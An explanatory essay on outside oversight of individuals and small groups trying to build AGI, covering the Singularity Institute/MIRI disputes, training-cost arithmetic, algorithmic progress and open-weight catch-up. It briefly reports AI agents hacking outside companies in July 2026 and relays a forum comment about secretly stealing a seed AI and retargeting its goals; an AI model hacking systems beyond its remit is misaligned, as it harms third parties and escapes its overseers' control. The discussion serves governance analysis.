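# Outside oversight of one person or a small group building artificial general intelligence

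## Who counts as a small builder, and how the question arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several large companies are trying to build one, and since about 2000 a few individuals and very small groups have tried or planned to do so. In the early 2000s, writers on mailing lists and web forums began arguing about whether outsiders should check such a group's work, and how. They had in mind a small nonprofit funded by donations, which has since given up on building AGI. The argument continues, and much of it now applies to the handful of people who run the largest laboratories.

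### The terms

People can disagree about what "nearly all" and "skilled" require in the definition of AGI above. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling a social situation. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, is the nonprofit of the previous paragraph under a later name.) Artificial superintelligence is a stronger notion. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* reserves the term for AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including economic, scientific and military work. Older texts often shift from AGI to superintelligence because many of their writers expected a general AI to improve itself very quickly, and much of the alarm in those texts depends on this shift.

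Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. The usual phrase in the early literature was "Friendly AI", which comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document on the architecture a benevolent artificial mind would need. The two terms differ slightly, because a system could be perfectly aligned with its builder's intentions and still be unfriendly to everyone else if those intentions are bad. So success at alignment does not remove the worry about a small builder, and in one respect makes it worse, since the builder's intentions would then take effect.

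Today's systems are neural networks, very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these numbers automatically. The computer tries the network on an example, measures how far the output falls short, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, which is why MIRI's briefing likens the finished models to black boxes. An inspector who reads the builder's code can therefore learn how the system was trained, but much less about what it will do.

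A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the number of FLOP used in training is the usual measure of a project's size. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. Each parameter takes about two operations per fragment to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Training a network of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. The figure matters for oversight because large amounts of computing need chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can sometimes see when they cannot see the research.

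An open-weight model is a trained model whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Someone who starts from one benefits from all the computing its first developer paid for. A small team can therefore end up with a more capable system than its own computing could have produced, so the team's FLOP total may be a poor measure of what the system can do.

### One person, a small company, an inner circle

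A small builder is one person trying to build AGI, or a group with the same aim in which a few people decide everything, no matter how many people it employs. People arguing about small builders often conflate three cases that have little else in common.

The simplest case is a lone developer. John Carmack, the programmer known for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, stepped back from his post at the headset maker Oculus in 2019 to work on AGI from home. By 2022 he had outside investors and a company, Keen Technologies. This is probably typical of promising solo projects, which stop being solo because they need money and help.

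Small builders also include small organisations with funders. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the charity at the centre of the old dispute, is now MIRI and no longer tries to build AGI. A commercial counterpart is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded with two partners in 2024 solely to build superintelligence.

The inner circle is the few people inside a large laboratory who in practice control its most capable system. OpenAI is the obvious example, though it is hard to tell who belongs to its inner circle. On paper, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company, has a good deal of authority. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Rob Wiblin describes that committee as governing safety and security practices across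 all of OpenAI. But an organisation chart cannot show whether its members, the chief executive or a few senior engineers could in fact redirect the system on a given day.

An argument that works for one of these cases may not work for another. If AGI turns out to need a vast data centre, there is less reason to worry about a person working from home, but no less reason to worry about an inner circle that already has one. A lone developer also has no colleagues to object, resign or talk to a journalist, whereas a large laboratory has thousands of employees who can, and they sometimes do act. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the industry to slow down after OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July 2026. An inner circle can ignore such a letter,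 however.

### What makes oversight "outside"

Outside oversight means that people who do not answer to the builder check the work, with access to information, power to stop the work, or both. Oversight arrangements differ in what the overseer may see, what the overseer may stop, and whom the overseer answers to.

Outsiders have knowledge of a project without power over it, or the reverse, more often than one might expect. An academic reviewer may read everything and have no power beyond publishing an unfavourable opinion. A donor, or a company that rents out computers, may be able to end a project overnight while understanding almost nothing about it. Each of these can count as a weak form of outside oversight.

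Self-regulation usually fails only on the third question. A builder who writes safety rules and applies them to himself can see and stop everything, which no outsider will ever be able to do. But he answers only to himself, so the check fails when his judgement or motives do. A board that the founder appoints has a milder form of the same defect. Its members may be able and stubborn, but if the founder can replace them, they can resist him only as long as he tolerates it.

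Real arrangements are less clear-cut than this. Paul Christiano sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but his main job is running a separate research group, the Alignment Research Center. He led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and has argued publicly that the industry should probably slow down now. He has a good deal of personal independence, but the committee belongs to the organisation whose work it governs, so it is an inside check by the definition used here.

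The third-party evaluators that large laboratories have promised to admit are closer to outside oversight. Townhall reports that after a White House meeting in September 2026, each developer agreed in an accord to embed such evaluators in its laboratories. They would be well placed to see what a developer is doing, but the column doesn't mention any power to halt the work. The accord is voluntary, so it is unclear what happens if a developer no longer wants an evaluator there. It also covers only the firms that signed it, and a small builder would probably not have been invited to join.

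### The institute that meant to build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2001 design document, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. In a review of its own changes of course, MIRI (2024) says the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem.

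The institute still wanted to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky explained in a talk that somebody had to make one if the world was to get one, and that the institute existed to do so. In 2011 its representatives told GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, that they were still laying the groundwork for such a project, and that with the right team it could cost several million dollars a year (Open Philanthropy, 2011). A group with the budget of a modest local charity was proposing to make, on behalf of everyone, what it regarded as the most consequential machine in history.

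Hibbard (2003) raised an early objection about accountability in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which faulted the institute for leaving the political process out of its plans. The more persistent demand for a check came in 2010 and 2011, chiefly from a user called XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site that had grown out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning.

XiXiDu donated to the institute and had given Yudkowsky permission to edit or delete any of his posts that seemed harmful. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (XiXiDu, 2010), he complained that he could follow the institute's arguments, which were consistent with one another, but could not tell whether they had any basis. They had not been peer reviewed or examined by any third party, yet people were giving the institute considerable sums of money. He asked where the probability estimates came from, and why well-known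 people who had thought about machine intelligence, such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share the alarm. By January 2011 the post had drawn over 500 comments. Some of the replies were patient, and many pointed him to Yudkowsky's earlier essays, which did little to answer his complaint about the lack of outside review.

In a later comment he made his shortest case for oversight, which was that clever people can be mistaken or wicked, or can seem cleverer than they are. He thought it possible, though not likely, that Yudkowsky was a villain, and thought hardly anyone around him was considering it. He argued that if nobody could prove the builders were friendly, somebody would have to watch them. He asked for third-party review of Yudkowsky's work, oversight, transparency, and progress reports, roadmaps and successes that others could confirm.

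His three reasons call for different remedies. A demonstration that others can repeat will expose someone who only appears clever. Catching a mistake requires a competent reviewer who looks in time. Neither remedy does much against a capable, careful builder with bad intentions, who can pass the demonstration and keep his purpose out of the paperwork. Of the three questions above, XiXiDu's list deals almost entirely with what overseers could see, and he never said who they would be or what they could forbid.

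The argument grew more heated in 2010, when Yudkowsky deleted a post from LessWrong because he believed the idea in it could harm people who read it, and would not discuss the idea in public. XiXiDu said several times that he did not object to censorship as such. He argued that when people in a powerful and unusual position claim to withhold something for the general good, the claim is not evidence of their real aims. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that anyone who sincerely thinks an idea dangerous cannot explain why without spreading it, and both sides were right. An honest builder and a dishonest one would give the same reason for secrecy, and readers of a web forum had no way to tell them apart.

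Other critics raised concerns that did not depend on Yudkowsky's character. One, in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, supposed for the sake of argument that the institute would get abundant money and first-rate researchers, but worried that it would then go ahead without properly weighing the costs and benefits or reconsidering as new information came in. The critic offered a modest remedy in which the institute could publish its reasons for each major strategic decision and the measures it used to judge its own projects. An opposing reply was that Yudkowsky could not program, so there was nothing to oversee.

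### What the institute became

The institute took its present name in 2013. Its bylaws from that year still listed building a smarter-than-human intelligence among its purposes, but only "as necessary". Yudkowsky still sounded like a builder in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He said that civilisation was not handling the problem and described the mission as "just go do it", though the work need not happen in MIRI's basement so long as the project that did it was careful enough. Dario Amodei, one of the people questioning him, doubted that an AI built with opaque statistical methods would necessarily be dangerous. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI laboratories, and in September 2026 he published an essay calling for slower gains in capability.

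MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017, and by the end of 2020 its leadership had concluded that the effort had largely failed. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the policy goal of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In an account of its own history, MIRI writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

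MIRI now advocates a globally coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium on developing superintelligence, because it believes that if anyone builds it soon with anything like current methods, the most likely result is human extinction. Four of its staff have drafted a treaty that would stop dangerous research through legal prohibitions and verification (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026). They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI altogether and favour specialised systems, such as those for cancer research (IBTimes UK, *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*,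 2026).

MIRI now asks far more of every builder than XiXiDu ever asked of the institute. It changed course mainly because it lost hope of solving alignment in time and found the public more willing to listen than it had expected. Neither reason concerns whether a small group deserves trust, so the change doesn't vindicate XiXiDu, and someone more optimistic could still adopt the old plan.

The questions from 2003 and 2010 therefore remain open, though there is now better evidence on some of them. Could one person or a few people get the money, computing power and staff that AGI requires? Is there any point in watching a builder who lacks technical skill? How much should the power that AGI might confer count against leaving anyone unchecked, and what might the people who build it want to do with it? Can a builder who means well and has thought hard still be wrong to go ahead? How would outsiders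 find a small project, and which laws would apply to it? What could they usefully inspect inside it? Who should the overseers be, given that they too can be incompetent, careless or ambitious, and might make matters worse?

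## Whether a few people could build AGI: money, computing power and staff

A project can be small in staff, money or computing power, and is often small in one but large in another. Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it raised 1 billion dollars in September 2024, and it raised about 2 billion more in April 2025. Reflection AI, a New York company that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded to build superintelligence, had about 60 staff when it raised 2 billion dollars in October 2025. Carmack's Keen Technologies started in 2022 with about 20 million dollars. All three are tiny by headcount, but no charity the size of the old Singularity Institute could match the first two's funding, or buy the computing power that such funding can.

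In 2008 a serious person could still believe that money, computing power and staff did not matter much. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is the best record of that belief and of the case against it. It collects posts from a long argument between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in the abilities of a single AI.

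### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky thought that one project could pull far ahead of everybody else. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that a well-designed mind would need so little data and computation that a small pool of programmers could teach it. Past a certain point it would start to improve itself, and each improvement would help it find the next. He expected its abilities to rise fast, but thought his argument would hold just as well if the rise took two years. Elsewhere in the debate, he estimated that about ten insights were still missing, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. If he was right, a few clever people could build AGI with ordinary computers.

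Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, keeps nearly all the gains to itself, and emerges with costs so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools for making better tools. Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart had seen what was coming earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, yet by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders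 and users.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much of what would let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. Hanson's list included large differences in resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information and shared technical standards make such a lead less likely, because rivals can copy whatever succeeds. Yudkowsky accepted the list after Hanson reworded the claim it supported. He also added recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

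*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, assessed the predictions in the debate that events had since tested and gave Hanson a modest lead. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before computer emulations of scanned human brains, and right to dismiss Cyc, a vast database of hand-entered facts that Hanson considered promising. But Hanson did better on the predictions that bear most on small builders. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that an improvement to one would not carry over to others. Instead, nearly the whole field settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer, so a better transformer helps people working on text, speech and images. Yudkowsky also expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power. But the current era is usually dated to 2012, when the makers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, wrote their code to run on graphics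 chips and could therefore train a much bigger network than before.

A reader of that review could fairly decide not to rely heavily on its score, since it is one person's reading of an untidy argument, and several commenters disputed parts of it.

Every project near the frontier so far has used an enormous amount of computing power. Yudkowsky argues that researchers use so much because they are not clever enough to do without it. He may be right, and nothing since 2008 rules out a human-level program that runs on a desktop. The convergence that Hanson foresaw makes a small group less likely to leap ahead privately, but makes it much easier for one to keep up.

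### What a training run costs

The research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, and labels both figures speculative. It gives no estimate for most of the closed models of 2026, so the largest run may well have used more. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

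Consider a more modest run of 10^25 FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. A chip of the Nvidia H100 generation can do roughly 10^15 operations a second on paper. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose that 40 percent of this is useful work, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Then:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours.

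Renting the chips at 2 dollars per chip-hour would cost about 14 million dollars. The run would take almost 800 years on a single chip and about two months on 5,000. At 30 percent utilisation and 4 dollars per chip-hour, the same run would cost 37 million dollars.

Real prices seem to be close to the example's. Anthropic has indicated that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI infers from this that the run took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the example's rate, a run of that size would cost 47 million dollars. This evidence is partly circular, because Epoch AI estimated the FLOP from the cost, so the match shows only that its assumptions about chips and prices resemble the ones here.

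A rich individual could afford fourteen million dollars, but that covers only one successful training run by people who already know exactly what to do. Finding that out takes many smaller runs, some of which fail. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says a laboratory has to establish that its methods are right before it commits to a long and costly run. Data also costs money. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Ten researchers at a million dollars a year each would add another $10 million a year. The resulting model would be roughly the size of GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier.

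At the same rate, a run as large as Grok 4's costs about 700 million dollars in rent. Safe Superintelligence could pay for that out of the 3 billion it had raised by April 2025, but Keen Technologies' first 20 million would cover only about 3 percent of it. A laboratory's total spending is much larger than the cost of any one run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, against 433 million in the whole of 2023. At that pace, Anthropic spends 3 billion dollars, as much as Safe Superintelligence had raised, in about four weeks.

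### How fast the price falls

Reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, even if chip prices don't fall, because developers find better methods and data. Estimates of how fast the cost falls differ enormously.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models on one scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They assumed that a model's score climbs along an S-shaped curve as its capability overtakes the difficulty of the test. Because many models share some tests, the method can compare two models that never took the same one. They then related capability, C, to training computation, F:

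C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra computing adds, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The average k was 0.168 across families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and C stays the same, log F must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. Because this is a natural logarithm, the computing needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

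That figure depends heavily on k. The three Llama families gave gains of 4, 5 and 20 times a year when taken separately, and the whole range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the family behind the highest figure but saw no strong reason to leave it out.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress more directly. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less computing power than any before them, and fits a line through them over time. The median of these lines implies that the computing power needed falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement gives about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. These figures may be so high partly because developers train their models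 to do well on the tests.

Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress cites published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but the author admits that this guess might be different on another day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, all between about 3 and 4 times a year, one of which is a guess by Dario Amodei.

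The table applies three of these estimates to the 14-million-dollar run, with the price of chips held constant.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Same capability after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | $2.3 million | $390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | $1.4 million | $140,000 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | $700,000 | $35,000 |

On the central figures, a well-paid professional would be able to afford a GPT-4-sized effort in two years. At a gain of 2 times a year, the low end for both Epoch AI and MIRI, it would still cost 3.5 million dollars by then.

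Epoch AI's essay gives reasons why a small builder may not get all of this gain. Much of it probably comes from better data, including text that stronger models produce. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the computing used to train the teacher. Distillation helps a developer catch up, but it requires a teacher, so nobody can use it to get past the best model in the world.

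Some methods also help more in large training runs than in small ones. In an experiment the essay describes, a transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design, the LSTM, at a scale of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Both scales are tiny by present standards, and extending the trend to real training runs is a very large extrapolation, as the essay acknowledges. If the trend does extend that far, part of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of cheap new ideas actually comes from larger training runs, and a person with a small budget will benefit less from it.

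### Catching up and being first

A developer that follows others can come very close to matching their models. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, about an eleventh of its figure for GPT-5. At the prices above, that training run would cost about 8 million dollars.

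A small builder can avoid even that cost by starting from the open weights. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its earlier estimate of three. The true gap is probably wider. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train towards, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Still, somebody with no training budget can start about half a year behind the leaders, given a machine big enough to run the model.

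Catching up with the leading developers is harder than matching their current systems, because the leaders keep improving. Suppose that methods improve sixfold a year for everyone, and that the leaders also use five times more computing each year. The leaders then improve by a factor of 30 a year, while a builder with a fixed budget improves by a factor of only 6 and falls further behind. That builder needs log 30 ÷ log 6, or about 1.9 years, to match each year of the leaders' progress. If methods instead improve by MIRI's figure of 20 times a year, the builder needs about 1.5 years.

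A small team could compete with less hardware if it knew something the other developers did not. Money alone doesn't secure the lead. Transformer reports that despite the size of Grok 4's training run, assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacked methods the other laboratories had. So a better idea can make up for a great deal of hardware, and a company like Safe Superintelligence presumably hopes to have one. It would then have to keep the idea secret while raising the money to use it at scale. Secrecy is easier with a small staff. In the comments under Yudkowsky's list of positions, one reader asked how many people he expected to stay quiet for two years, and another pointed to Apple and the hedge funds, which keep secrets fairly well with far more employees than a small team has. But those firms guard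 products and trading strategies, whereas AI researchers change employers often and can rebuild a method from memory.

The other way out is the one Yudkowsky described, in which the AI takes over the research and a shortage of staff matters much less. Whether progress would also keep accelerating depends on how much improvement each addition to the research effort yields. In the model that Epoch AI's essay discusses, each round of improvement leads to a larger one if this value is above 1, and the process fizzles out if it is below 1. Estimates fall on both sides of 1, and a small builder's prospects are worse if the best methods show their advantage only in very large runs.

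Even if Yudkowsky is right about self-improvement, it is unlikely to start with a small independent group. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and a group that rents a few thousand could run far fewer automated researchers. The small group most likely to be first is therefore an inner circle within an organisation that already has large amounts of computing power.

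### When many people can do it

A person or small group could do harm without being the first to build AGI. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), by Asya Bergal, describes a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. The builders in this scenario don't have to be rich or brilliant, because a large laboratory pays for the first success and the cost of repeating it then falls each year until thousands of people can afford it.

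How long this takes depends on the same yearly gain. Suppose, for illustration, that the first AGI needs 10^28 FLOP. At the prices above, that run would cost 14 billion dollars, which only a few companies could pay. With a sixfold gain each year, the cost would fall to 14 million dollars in just under four years. With a 20-fold gain it would take a little over two years, and with a twofold gain about ten. We can't tell from current evidence whether the world would have two years to prepare or ten.

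The number of large models is already growing. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, and projects about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030 if trends continue. Many of these models will come from the same few developers. Epoch AI also notes that a lot of AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories, where other developers could use it, although the laboratories' share may grow considerably within a few years. Much of the rest belongs to a few companies that rent it out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

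The scenario would arrive soonest if an AGI's weights became public, whether a developer released them or a thief did. Nobody would then need to repeat the training, and the remaining barrier would be the cost of running the system. According to Epoch AI, that cost is also falling, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year for a fixed level of performance. The scenario would be much less likely if leading developers kept their best models closed and secure, if AGI depended on methods that work only at enormous scale, or if running one well took a data centre. It also matters whether alignment gets cheaper as other costs fall. Bergal's worry depends on a safe system being harder to build than an unsafe one. If the method for building a safe system were public and added no cost, at least the careless builders would probably use it.

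Overseers achieve more by stopping a small follower in the early years, when only a few can build AGI and the builders are easiest to count. Stopping one achieves little if a hundred others can do the same thing the next month.

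## Whether a builder without technical skill needs oversight

Cheaper computing only helps people who know how to use it. Someone who can pay for a training run but can't write the code, choose the data or recognise a failed experiment will probably lose the money. In 2011, one participant in the dispute over the Singularity Institute said that nobody needed to watch such a person.

### The exchange of March 2011

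In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who later became the institute's executive director, posted *A Brief Overview of Machine Ethics* on LessWrong. It introduced some academic papers on designing machines that act ethically, but commenters soon began discussing the institute, and XiXiDu repeated his demand for outside review. He asked what people would expect to see if a villain were posing as Yudkowsky, since a villain could have written the same essays about reasoning.

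A commenter posting as Quirinus Quirrell replied that XiXiDu, who wanted oversight of Yudkowsky, had missed one fact: "Eliezer Yudkowsky can't program." Quirrell said that Yudkowsky had never published a nontrivial piece of software and did not spend his time coding. This made him a "muggle", the Harry Potter books' word for a person without magic, and meant he could not write an AGI. In Quirrell's account, the hero of the story would be whoever wrote the AI or set its goals, and that person had not yet appeared. Yudkowsky had cast himself as the old wizard who shows the hero the way, and so wanted to oversee somebody else.

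The commenter doubted that the wizard deserved trust either. If the hero came to Yudkowsky with a seed AI, a program designed to improve itself, Yudkowsky would know that the program existed before anyone had switched it on. The commenter thought that finding this out was the hardest part of any plan to steal the program and give it new goals, and advised would-be builders to keep it secret from Yudkowsky and ask Quirrell for input instead.

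The comment is partly a joke. Professor Quirrell is a character in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky was publishing in instalments at the time. TV Tropes, a fan-written guide to fiction, describes Quirrell as a brilliant sociopath. The commenter may not have believed all of it, but the argument about programming is natural and doesn't depend on who made it.

A short reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, disputed the facts. He said he had programmed in C++, Python and Java, and had written BASIC programs on a ZX80, an early home computer, when he was five or six. He admitted that he hadn't coded much recently because he was better at other things. Someone asked whether he had once claimed to have written hundreds of thousands of lines of code. He thought that sounded about right, but said it wasn't good code, since he had been young and working alone.

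XiXiDu also disagreed with Quirrell, for another reason. He did not expect AGI to be a simple program that somebody could run away with. He thought it would more likely consist of many separate achievements, none of them dangerous alone. Elsewhere in the thread he said he had seen nothing to suggest that Yudkowsky could get far without a billion dollars and a team of mathematicians and other specialists. So he and Quirrell agreed that Yudkowsky could not build an AGI by himself. XiXiDu wanted oversight anyway, partly so that donors could tell a trickster or a hopeless case from someone who deserved more money. He imagined a builder who takes donations for thirty years and turns out to have written a chatbot. (The example has aged oddly.)

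### What the argument assumes

Quirrell argues that overseeing Yudkowsky is pointless because only someone able to write an AGI can misuse one, and Yudkowsky is not able to write one. This conclusion doesn't quite follow even if both premises are true, because overseers might be looking for something other than misuse, such as honest mistakes or wasted donations.

The first premise is hard to defend. People who can't do a job themselves usually pay someone who can, and the institute's representatives had told GiveWell that its plan was to find the right team. A funder can attach conditions to the money. A chief executive can decide what a system is for and when to release it without reading its code, and an investor or a board can take over a project that somebody else started. In Quirrell's own story, the wizard who steals the seed AI could not have written it.

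The premise was more plausible in 2011 than it is now. Quirrell pictured a programmer writing the AI's goals into its code by hand, so anyone who couldn't program couldn't choose them. Developers now shape behaviour mainly through training examples and written instructions, and changing what a finished model does takes much less skill than building the model.

A lone expert is more worrying in one respect than a founder who can't do the technical work, because the founder has to rely on colleagues who might object. But those colleagues work for the founder, who can replace them and needs fewer of them as software takes over their work.

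The second premise concerns only present skill, and a person who once wrote hundreds of thousands of lines of bad code can presumably learn to write better code. Quirrell's evidence was also thin. Yudkowsky had published no software, but a builder who keeps everything secret wouldn't publish any either.

Programming may not be the right skill to ask about. Training a large model takes people who can keep thousands of chips working together, but also people who can choose the data, design experiments and decide which results to believe. Carmack would pass a programming test, but the result wouldn't show whether his ideas about AGI were any good. The head of a large laboratory who had never written code would fail the same test.

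Someone also has to assess the builder's skill. Builders have reasons to exaggerate their ability to donors and understate it to regulators, so their own accounts are unreliable. The 2011 thread contained a stranger's impression of Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's impression of himself. A reliable finding that a builder is too unskilled to matter would have to come from an outsider who had examined the builder, and that examination would already be a modest form of oversight.

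Quirrell also left out accidents. One participant in the thread said that the most dangerous people in history tended to be well-intentioned and deluded, and were rarely rational villains. To cause an accident, a deluded builder needs only enough skill to get a system running, not enough to aim it at a chosen target.

### GiveWell's assessment of the institute

The following year an outsider, Holden Karnofsky, did look at the institute's competence. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, had read most of what the institute published and interviewed its representatives. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He thought its case was badly argued, and he saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to the task they had set themselves.

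He was assessing the organisation as a whole and had little interest in whether anyone there could program. His main complaint was that the institute avoided feedback. A company learns quickly that a product is bad when nobody buys it, but the institute had set itself no comparable test. He suggested that it seek endorsements from impressive people or make a harmless invention that others could see was valuable, preferably one that would sell. He also thought its supporters had poor evidence for believing that they reasoned unusually well, and that this belief made them too quick to blame disagreement on other people's irrationality. Although the institute meant to build a Friendly AI or develop the theory for one, its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books.

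The most concrete item on Karnofsky's list was the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, which was 22 percent of its $541,080 budget that year. He thought a theft this large in so small an organisation showed a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism and conceded that many of the complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence. In his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he argued that the institute was improving quickly and that reforming it would probably be easier than starting again, because it already had donors, staff and experience of an unusual kind of work. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky distinguished choosing the right mathematical problems from managing people, which Karnofsky's criticism had treated as one ability. He thought his writings showed that he could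 choose the right problems, but he had never claimed to be good at managing people and had kept trying to get others to do it.

That is a reasonable defence of a researcher, but a much weaker defence of a builder. Someone who runs a project to build AGI has to decide whom to hire, who gets access to the system and what to do when a test goes badly. An organisation that loses a fifth of its budget to a thief could lose its model weights the same way. Karnofsky answered that the broader the institute's mission was, the more impressive its team ought to be. By that standard, a group that proposes to build AGI needs a very impressive team.

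The discussion also shows how a small organisation views an ordinary check. One reader's friend, who studied accounting, was shocked to find that no outside accountant audited the institute's statements. The institute replied that it would first need to hire a bookkeeper to put its records in order, and that it believed most charities of its size went without an audit because of the expense. It said that getting free help from an accounting firm was about number 27 on its urgent to-do list, and that donors who cared enough could earmark gifts for an audit.

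The charity's board expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft. It discussed whether to stay silent, but decided to report. Another commenter knew of a charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody. If overseers penalise builders for the failures they admit, builders will report fewer failures.

Karnofsky did not think better management would have made the institute safe. He imagined that it had designed a Friendly AI and believed its safety proof was airtight, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute switched the system on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

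Whether skill makes a builder safer matters a good deal here, as a toy calculation shows. Let s stand for a builder's skill, from 0 to 1. Suppose the chance of building a working AGI equals s, and the chance that a finished one causes a catastrophic accident is 1 − s. The overall chance of catastrophe is then:

s × (1 − s)

This is zero for a completely incompetent builder, who never finishes, and for a perfect expert, who makes no mistakes. It is highest, at 25 percent, when s is one half, so on these assumptions a half-competent builder needs oversight most.

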